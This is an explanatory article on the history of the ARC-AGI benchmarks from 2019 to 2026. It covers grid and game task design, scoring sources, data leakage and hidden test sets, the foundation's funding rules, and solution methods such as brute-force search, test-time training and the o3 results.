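# The ARC-AGI benchmarks, 2019 to 2026: design, scoring and saturation

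## What an ARC task asks, and who runs the tests

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three tests built to measure how efficiently an AI system learns something new. François Chollet, a Google researcher and creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published the first in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The first two versions consist of grid puzzles, and the third consists of small games.

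ARC's designers look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. Many AI tests require expert knowledge, but ARC tasks involve no language or facts about the world. They assume only core knowledge, the psychologists' term for basic notions such as objects, number and simple geometry that people have at birth or acquire very early.

### A grid puzzle from start to finish

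A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and then one more input without an output. A single hidden rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains an example with four cells per grid, in which digits stand for colours and 0 marks an empty cell.

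| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Each example input has one coloured cell, and each output has that colour in all four cells. The obvious rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour is present, which gives four 8s for the test input. The examples also fit the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column", because the coloured cell is in that column in all three inputs. That rule fails on the test input, where the 8 is at the bottom right. The colour 8 is also absent from the examples. The solver has to pick the rule that works on a case the examples do not cover, which is a small instance of the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

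Grids in ARC tasks range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with up to ten colours. A task usually has three examples, though it can have from two to ten, and usually one test input. The solver must choose the height and width of the answer before filling it in. An answer counts only if its shape and every cell match the solution, so a 30-by-30 grid with one wrong cell scores zero. Some developers track the share of correct cells while they work, but this doesn't count towards the score.

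The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* give people and AI systems two attempts, or submitted answers, per test input, although the README of the public repository, ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, still gives three. To check that people could solve the tasks, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public in San Diego in early 2025. It kept an evaluation task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, which does not mean that a typical person can solve every task.

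### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the finished examples with an environment that the player has to explore. At each step, the AI system receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played it with access to a code sandbox, it wrote one program to find a way through the maze, another for combat and a third to model the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone playing for the first time has to learn about the maze, the combat and the patrols by moving around. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many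 moves that takes compared with first-time human players.

### Public tasks and hidden tasks

A test can't measure learning if the system has already seen the questions. A developer with enough training data can train a system to do well on any fixed set of puzzles, and a high score is then weak evidence of how well it would handle a new one. ARC Prize therefore keeps some of its tasks hidden, at two levels of secrecy.

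ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles, ranging from very easy to very hard, and 120 public evaluation puzzles on which developers can check their progress. Anyone can access these puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public puzzles of each type, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which holds 100 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 120 in ARC-AGI-2. The set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies' servers, where the models run. It requires the companies to agree to retain no data, but concedes in its *Official Testing Policy* that some leakage over time is possible.

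The private set, which almost nobody outside the foundation has seen, determines the final ranking in the annual competition. It is the same size as the semi-private set.

ARC Prize also guards against leakage by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and by watching the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so some gap is normal, and if it narrows, the hidden tasks may have leaked as well. This check is unreliable for models that get nearly everything right on both sets, because the gap then closes with or without a leak.

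### Verified, community and Kaggle scores

Published ARC-AGI scores come from three sources, and a percentage means little until the reader knows which one produced it.

ARC Prize produces the verified scores itself, on the semi-private set. It chooses which models to test, and it tests a commercial model only if the provider earns more than $10 million a month from its service. It reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at more than the benchmark. Each score comes from one run, so small differences deserve little weight. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and its predecessor GPT-6 scored 95.0%, a difference of one puzzle.

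For the two puzzle versions, a verified model receives the task and returns a grid, without running code or searching the web. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also need a harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the minimal Standard harness, in which the model keeps only its own notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's memory features.

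Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. A timeout is a time limit after which a request or a whole run is cut off. A retry is a request sent again after an error, a timeout or an unusable reply. It does not use up an attempt, because the system has not yet submitted an answer. ARC Prize reports that requests fail permanently more often when it sets a model to reason for longer, and it sometimes publishes no result for such a setting. If a run ends early, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as wrong.

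The testing policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run. The published GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so the foundation has not kept to that limit.

Community scores are mostly self-reported and mostly for public tasks. ARC Prize gives each submission a light review and verifies only extraordinary ones. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an entry called Tycho, dated 29 July 2026, has 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The highest verified score up to that date was 30.16%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The way results are counted can widen such a gap. Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% on the public games with their own harness. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with a second model and kept the higher score. They describe this procedure openly, and it is reasonable as a demonstration, but the result is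 not comparable to a single verified run.

Public scores also can't safely be converted into semi-private ones. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set and expects semi-private scores to be higher.

The makers of an open-source system can ask for verification. ARC Prize then runs their code on the semi-private tasks, within 12 hours, and accepts the score if it is within 10 percentage points of the public one on ARC-AGI-1, within 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or within 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

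Kaggle scores come from the annual ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. ARC Prize bars internet access during the evaluation, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and prizewinners must publish their code. All teams get the same hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the 2026 limits as four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. To fit an open model with 176 billion parameters into those limits, Frieder had to remove parts of it and store much of the rest at three-bit precision. Kaggle scores therefore measure what teams can do on modest hardware, whereas verified scores measure what leading companies' models can do at a far higher price.

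Despite its name, the competition's "public leaderboard" for ARC-AGI-2, which contestants watch during the year, uses the semi-private puzzles. The final ranking uses the private ones. Frieder's 87.22% is a public-leaderboard score, while Yi-Chia Chen's winning 91.25% is from the private set. Faisal (2026) reported Chen's result in *ARC Prize 2026* after the foundation announced the winners on 4 December.

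### The foundation, its donors and its rules

The ARC Prize foundation writes the tests, runs them and publishes the results, so the value of a verified score depends heavily on the foundation. Chollet and Mike Knoop, of the software company Zapier, founded it, and it dates its founding to April 2024. Greg Kamradt is its president, and all three sit on the board. ARC Prize describes the project's first year as the work of a small, self-funded team, with Chollet and Knoop volunteering as hosts of the competition.

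The money now comes from individuals, foundations and AI companies. Early supporters included the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology executives Dharmesh Shah and Aaron Levie. In late 2025 ARC Prize announced its first donations from AI labs, to pay for more and better ARC-AGI-3 games, the software to run them and wider access for researchers. It also accepts free computing credits from companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists the venture capital firm a16z as a donor of an undisclosed amount.

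ARC Prize's policy is meant to keep this money from influencing the scores. Sponsors get no special access to hidden tasks and no say over what the foundation tests, how it tests or when it publishes. The foundation must publish a model's results within 30 days of the model's public release. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a lab whose models the foundation tests and stay out of decisions about that lab. Three outside academics, Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University, review the policy, though not each result. The most useful safeguard for outsiders is probably that the foundation publishes its testing code, model outputs for the puzzles and replays of the games, so anyone can look for errors.

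The rules are weaker on the design of the tests. The policy denies sponsors any special influence over benchmark development, but ARC Prize also tells prospective donors that some of them may join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and that significant contributors may be invited onto the board. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A lab that helped to choose what the next test measures would benefit even if it never saw a hidden task. It is unclear whether any lab has taken such a role. Chollet and Knoop also have their own AI lab, Ndea, and the duty to step aside covers testing and publication but not decisions about what the next benchmark should contain.

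### The three versions at the end of 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 had reached that point by late 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, dated between June and November 2026, that all scored exactly 98.5%. The same ten scored between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used the word "saturates" for the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the strongest models with the Provider Adapter harness, but it still separates the others. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the ten that scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3.

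The human times in the table come from different kinds of evidence. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a measured average for its puzzles and only a general remark about the older ones. The ARC-AGI-3 figure follows from the foundation's test sessions, in which people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. The top scores are verified results up to 20 November 2026, except the Standard harness score, which Faisal reported in December.

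| Version | Format | Released | Human time per task | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 2019 | Often almost instant | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 2.7 minutes on average | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 25 March 2026 | About 10 minutes per game | 100% with the Provider Adapter harness (GPT-6.2 Astra); 81.2% with the Standard harness (Claude Fable 5.2) |

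## 2019 to 2023: a definition of intelligence turned into a test

ARC-AGI-1 grew out of a criticism of how researchers measured progress in AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that the field kept building systems to beat people at one task after another, and that a high score on a task reveals little about a system's intelligence.

Chollet argues that good chess is a fair sign of a person's general abilities, because people have to use those abilities to learn the game. The developers of a chess program can write the necessary knowledge into it, and its play then reflects their intelligence more than its own. Training data can also produce skill without general ability. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after playing the equivalent of tens of thousands of years against itself, yet much weaker players found reliable ways to beat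 it within days of getting access. Chollet points out that with unlimited data, a system could reach any level of skill by looking up the nearest stored case, but it would still be unable to handle anything new.

Developers can therefore raise a system's skill by giving it more prior knowledge or training data. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence must account for how much of each a system needed, and he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

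### The formula in simplified form

Without its finer detail, Chollet's formula looks like this:

> intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts. Experience is the new information about the task that it gains from data. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that a learner can't get from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet measures all three by algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that does a given job) and states each as a share of the full solution. His full definition also weights tasks by importance and averages over the possible courses of training.

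Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so they would tie on a leaderboard that lists only skill. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.1 of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 2.5, while the second needs 0.7 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.6.

A task with no generalisation difficulty adds nothing to the score, however well the system does it, because the numerator is zero. The score also depends on which tasks are averaged, and Chollet chose the range of tasks that people can learn. The formula counts only information, so a system that uses far more electricity for the same learning gets the same score.

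The formula depends on the length of the shortest program, which no program can find in general, so nobody can calculate it for a real system. ARC is designed to hold the formula's denominator, priors and experience, constant instead. If every test-taker brings the same priors and sees the same few examples, the percentage of puzzles solved can stand in for efficiency. A developer can easily break that condition by training a system on many thousands of similar puzzles, which raises its priors and its score without making it more efficient.

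### How the formula shaped the puzzles

To give people and machines the same priors, Chollet turned to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that he took mainly from Elizabeth Spelke. ARC uses four groups of these priors, and *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) gives examples of each. The first group covers how objects hold together and affect each other on contact, as when a block falls until it hits something. The second covers goals, such as drawing the shortest path through a maze. The third covers counting, sorting and sums below ten, and the fourth covers geometry, including rotations, scaling and lines. Chollet designed the public training puzzles to show all of these priors so that machines could learn them.

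He left out language for the same reason. ARC Prize argues that tasks in written English would handicap any system that had not read huge amounts of text and any person who doesn't know English.

The small number of examples limits the system's experience. Chollet also made the tasks by hand and gave each its own rule, because a developer could have imitated a task-generating program to produce unlimited training data. The hidden test set keeps developers from building solutions to the test tasks into their systems. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to both the system and its developers, and he called the ability to solve such tasks developer-aware generalisation.

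The grid format makes answers easy to mark. In 1967 the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published puzzles in which the solver has to say what distinguishes one set of drawings from another, and a person has to judge whether the description is right. An ARC solver instead applies its rule to a new grid, and a computer can check the answer cell by cell. A full-size grid can be filled in 10^900 ways, so guessing is hopeless.

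Chollet admitted that the test had several weaknesses. He had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle required. With only about 1,000 puzzles, some probably overlapped, and a shortcut might solve many of them without anything like intelligence. He proposed public contests partly to find out whether such a shortcut existed, since competitors would soon discover it.

The evidence that people found the puzzles easy was also limited at first. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tried the private set and scored 97% and 98%. A later New York University study gave each public evaluation puzzle to ten online workers, and 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten. As with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

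### The 2020 contest and brute-force search

The first contest ran on Kaggle in 2020 and drew 913 teams competing for $20,000 in prizes, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A commentator recalls in *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* that the organisers were confident nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden puzzles. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes as Icecuber, won with a score of 20.6%, using a program that involved no machine learning.

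Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it, filling in the inside of a shape or erasing a colour. Some come in several variants, such as one for each colour, which brings the total to 142. The program tries chains of up to four functions. If a puzzle's rule is "cut out the largest shape and flip it", a chain of two solves it, with one function cutting out the shape and the other flipping it.

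The program finds that chain by search rather than reasoning. It applies every function to all the example inputs and the test input, then applies every function to the results, and so on. When a chain turns every example input into the right output, its result for the test input becomes a candidate answer. There are about 400 million chains of exactly four functions, but many give the same grid (turning a grid upside down twice changes nothing), and the program stores each distinct result only once. It can still store as many as ten million results per puzzle.

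If no chain fits exactly, a second routine stacks several partial results, treating the background as transparent, and looks for the combination closest to the example outputs. The program then ranks its candidates, favoring simpler ones, and submits the top three, the contest's limit at the time.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee sort the failures of such programs into three kinds. The rule may need an operation that the programmer never wrote. The functions may be able to express the rule, but only in a chain too long to find in the time available. Or the program may find a rule that fits every example and is still wrong, like "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" in the four-cell puzzle described earlier. Adding functions helps with the first kind but makes the search longer and produces more false rules. Allowing chains of five would reach deeper rules but multiply the number of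 chains by 142.

Wind's result was good engineering, but by Chollet's definition it is weak evidence of the program's intelligence. Wind had studied the public puzzles and built the operations they tended to need into the program, so most of its skill came from priors. ARC Prize likewise describes brute-force search as a demonstration of skill, not intelligence.

Learning systems did much worse. Chollet and colleagues report that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Vlad Golubev, who placed third, had some success with decision trees, a much simpler kind of machine learning. For puzzles whose answer is a piece cut out of the input, Golubev trained a small classifier on each puzzle's own examples to predict where to cut. This solved 7% of the private set.

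### What the pooled entries could solve

The winner's 20.6% understated how much of ARC brute-force search could solve. When Chollet and colleagues reviewed all the 2020 submissions, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, and that all of those teams had used some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the dataset could be solved this way and was not useful for measuring general intelligence.

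The 49% is probably somewhat generous to the search programs because it includes every puzzle that any entry solved, whereas a single system would have to pick the right answer out of hundreds without knowing which it was. Even so, if simple search could in principle solve almost half the puzzles, a rise in scores from 20% to 40% in the following years might reflect only better search.

Another flaw was that the contest had no separate final test. Teams received scores as they worked, and those scores came from the same 100 private puzzles that decided the ranking. All four contests up to 2024 used these puzzles, and by then participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the hidden puzzles, and a team can improve by keeping any change that happens to raise its score.

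### The ARCathons

Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos, ran the next two contests, called ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, with $100,000 in prizes each. By the end of the second, the best score on the private set was 33%, about 12 points higher than three years earlier.

Most of that came from better collections of grid operations. The best known is a small programming language by Michael Hodel, who used it to write solutions to all 400 training puzzles, as *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) describes. These solutions gave later researchers correct programs to learn from.

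Bober-Irizar and Banerjee steered the search with a neural network by adapting DreamCoder, a system that writes programs while a network learns which operations suit which puzzle. The network cut the number of programs the system had to try to find a solution by a factor of about ten. DreamCoder still tried 3.1 billion programs on the 800 public puzzles. It solved 70 of the 400 training puzzles and 18 of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles, well behind Wind's hand-written search.

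MindsAI, the team that won in 2023, instead used a language model that kept training on the examples of each hidden puzzle, a technique known as test-time training (*Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*, 2025).

Lab42 and Chollet also planned a second dataset, aiming for 5,000 tasks. The first had been "the work of a single person", and they invited the public to submit puzzles to make the new one larger and more varied.

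### Why larger language models made little progress

Language models grew much larger in these years, but their ARC scores hardly improved. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers gave it the tasks directly. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested later models by writing each grid as rows of digits. They first allowed one answer per puzzle. In a second test they allowed three, and the model also saw rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle. The table shows how many puzzles each model solved.

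| Model | Training puzzles (of 400), one answer / three | Evaluation puzzles (of 400), one answer / three |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (Meta) | 7 / 13 | 0 / 1 |
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | 18 / 37 | 5 / 13 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22 / 40 | 4 / 13 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 59 / 85 | 15 / 32 |

Larger models did better, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee expected that to continue, but the gains were small relative to the cost. The smallest LLaMA model solved 1 evaluation puzzle, and one about ten times its size solved 13. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, scored 8%.

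Chollet and colleagues attribute this to how the models worked. Developers trained a model once on a vast amount of text and then froze it. Given a new problem, it could only match it to patterns it had already seen, and ARC's puzzles were meant to fit none of them. More data gave it more patterns but no way to combine them into a new rule while working on a puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation adds that models that answer without a reasoning phase still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of further growth.

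That is good evidence that size alone wasn't enough, but it doesn't quite show that the early models could only recall. GPT-4 solved some evaluation puzzles, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that language models tended to solve different puzzles from those the search programs solved. But the public puzzles had been on the web since 2019, so some of these successes may have come from memory.

### The objection that ARC is too narrow

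Some critics doubt the definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

The more damaging objection is that ARC tests only a tiny part of what Chollet's definition covers. His formula averages over the whole range of tasks that people can learn, while ARC contains only puzzles about transforming small coloured grids. A system might be good at these puzzles and nothing else, or it might reason well in general but fail because it handles grids badly.

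Some evidence supports the second possibility. A language model reads a grid as one long line of text, so two cells that touch vertically can be far apart in that text. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee let GPT-4 see rotated and flipped versions of the evaluation puzzles, its score more than doubled, though part of the gain must come from having three answers instead of one. GPT-4 also gave a grid of the wrong size, or no grid, for 233 of the 800 puzzles. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 beat people on digit puzzles modelled on a standard intelligence test, so the results depended a good deal on the choice of puzzle.

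Melanie Mitchell, now an outside reviewer of ARC Prize's policy, doubted that the digit puzzles showed much about reasoning. She and her colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easier ARC-style puzzles in groups that each vary one idea, such as inside and outside. A solver should manage the variations only if it has grasped the idea rather than found a lucky shortcut. In a 2023 comparison by Mitchell, Alessandro Palmarini and Arsenii Moskvichev, people scored 91% on these puzzles and GPT-4 scored 33%. On the simplest ones, a version of GPT-4 given the grids as images did worse than the one given them as text.

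So the text format can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4's failures. ConceptARC is a better check on whether a solver has understood a rule, but it uses the same coloured grids and can't show whether ARC scores reflect other abilities. Now that models score near the top on ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) tests understanding again on that benchmark, by checking whether a model that has worked out a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

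Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predicted anything outside ARC, and he wanted large studies to find out. He speculated that, because similar tests predict how well people do across a wide range of mental work, a machine that solved ARC at a human level, starting from human-like priors, should be able to learn many other jobs from a few demonstrations.

The analogy with people is weak. In people, puzzle scores correlate with other abilities because the same brain does all of it, but a program written for puzzles, such as Wind's, has no other abilities for its score to predict.

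The ARC Prize Foundation now has a better argument that ARC-AGI scores can predict wider ability. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while language models grew, then rose sharply when the first models with a reasoning phase appeared in late 2024, and models of that kind later became useful coding agents. Unlike Wind's program, these were general systems, so their scores could have predicted abilities beyond the test. But this is a single episode, and the foundation drew the connection afterwards.

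## 2024: a million-dollar prize and the o3 result

Knoop and Chollet launched ARC Prize 2024 in June of that year, offering $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They also offered smaller prizes for the highest-scoring teams and the best papers. Chollet and colleagues write that each team's program was allowed less than 12 hours to solve 100 puzzles on a single graphics processor.

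By the time the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had sent in 17,789 entries, and none had reached 85%. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. MindsAI, the winner of the 2023 ARCathon, scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it received no prize.

The best private score rose by about 12 points between 2020 and 2023, then by another 22 during the five months of the contest. Greater attention explains part of the faster progress. The 2020 contest had offered only $20,000. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize (2024) reports, at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and the organizers had heard from several large labs with internal projects. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for so long partly because few well-funded groups had worked on it.

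### How test-time training works

The other part of the explanation is test-time training, which MindsAI had brought to ARC in 2023. For each puzzle, a program uses the puzzle's examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MindsAI kept its 2024 version private, but *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the ARChitects' method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

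Three examples are far too few to train on, so the program first makes more. In the four-cell puzzle described earlier, each output fills the grid with the one colour in the input. The program hides each of the three outputs in turn and has the model predict it from the other two examples, which gives three practice puzzles. It then makes many copies of each puzzle, rotating or flipping all the grids in a copy the same way and swapping the colours.

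The rotated copies help with this puzzle because the coloured cell is in the left column in all three examples. A quarter turn clockwise moves it to the top row, so the rule "use the colour in the left column" fails, while the correct rule still fits every copy. Swapping colours also gives the model practice with the colour 8, which the original examples lack.

The program then trains the model on the copies. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 copies per puzzle. To save computing, they kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, separately for each puzzle.

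The adjusted model then attempts the real test input. The program gives it the puzzle in several orientations and converts each answer back to the original orientation. The MIT system submits the two most common grids as its two attempts.

The ARChitects searched more thoroughly. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and gives each possible next cell a probability. Their program follows every partial grid whose overall probability stays above a threshold. It then has the model rate each finished grid in every orientation, and multiplies the ratings. If one grid gets 0.5 in one orientation and 0.01 in another, while a second gets 0.2 in both, the products are 0.005 and 0.04, so the second grid wins. This catches a common kind of error, in which the model makes an early mistake, can't go back and change it, and ends up with a wrong grid that it rates as very likely. The same grid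 often gets a low rating in another orientation.

Test-time training raised the MIT model's score on the public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. In a smaller trial on 80 puzzles, leaving out the rotated, flipped and recoloured copies cut the score by more than half. The ARChitects' published system solved 71.6% of the public evaluation puzzles for about two cents each.

Learning from each puzzle's own examples accounts for only part of these scores. The teams had also trained their models beforehand on many ARC-like puzzles. One collection available to contestants held 400,000, and MindsAI also trained on the public evaluation set. In Chollet's terms, this training added to the systems' priors.

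The MIT team's combined entry also scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set, whose puzzles its developers could see, but only 47.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize accepted a gap of up to 10 points. Some of the gap may have come from differences in difficulty, since ARC Prize suspected that its sets were not equally hard for people.

### Having a model write programs

A language model can also write a program that carries out the rule, and a computer can run that program on the examples to see whether it works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about six days building such a system around OpenAI's GPT-4o. Greenblatt (2024) explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the model wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. The system picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each one produced, and collected about 3,000 corrected versions. It then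 chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

The system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles with three attempts each, and 48% with two. A version that wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize. GPT-4o scored 5% on the same set answering directly with a single attempt, so most of the difference came from the procedure around the model.

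Greenblatt's system could test its programs against the examples and throw out those that failed. The ARChitects had no such test for a predicted grid and could only check how consistently their model gave it a high probability. But some rules are probably easier to apply than to put into code. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, who won the contest's top paper prize, direct prediction solved 43% of the puzzles, program writing solved 38%, and the two together solved 56.75%.

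The weakness of program writing was that it needed so much computing. Before the correction step, Greenblatt's score rose by about 3 points each time the number of programs doubled, and Greenblatt estimated that the full method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score now depends on both the system and the amount of computing it uses, because any system that searches can score higher by searching longer.

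Greenblatt also disputed Chollet's view that language models learn nothing after training. He argued that a few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples for its guesses to be close to the rule. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only a little learning, because the model needed thousands of tries.

### The o3 preview

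OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024, six weeks after the contest closed. Like its predecessor o1, o3 is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. A preview of o1 had scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles.

OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3 and chose the two settings. The preview worked through each puzzle 6 times in the cheaper setting and 1,024 times in the expensive one. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the costs as ARC Prize revised them in December 2025.

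| Samples per puzzle | Semi-private score | Public evaluation score | Cost per semi-private puzzle | Time per semi-private puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The high-compute run passed the 85% target but could not win the grand prize, which required published code that ran within Kaggle's limits. On the public puzzles, it also did far better than a typical person. The average participant in a New York University study of online workers solved 60.2% of them. But the high-compute run used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run to score about 12 percentage points higher on the semi-private puzzles.

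The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize based them on the prices of other models and changed them twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate for the cheaper setting, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro, so *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, gives $200 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $20,000 for the more expensive one. At $200 each, the cheaper run on the 100 semi-private puzzles would have exceeded the $10,000 limit under which it qualified for the public leaderboard. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

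OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the Kaggle teams had trained on those puzzles too. But ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from the training.

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have achieved it. He thought o3 could build a new procedure for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, which older models could not do. He admitted that this was speculation, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

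Chollet wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". Even in the expensive setting, o3 failed on about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy. He expected it to score under 30% on the new puzzles he was preparing for ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95%. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

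The o3 result also led ARC Prize to require a cost alongside every score. Chollet's 2019 formula had not included cost.

### The o3 that went on sale

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It gives no official score at high because too many requests failed. By mid-2025, the high setting had scored 60.8% at about 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

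OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It had less computing power for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and OpenAI published nothing that shows how much each one mattered. The preview's 75.7% and 87.5% are therefore evidence of what OpenAI could achieve at the end of 2024, but little evidence of what its customers could do.

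### Why the preview ended the main contest

In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the o3 preview as "effectively solving" the challenge. Chollet wrote more cautiously that ARC-AGI-1 was "now saturating", and not only because of o3. A large combination of low-compute Kaggle entries could now score 81% on the private set, so systems running on ordinary hardware were also getting close to the target.

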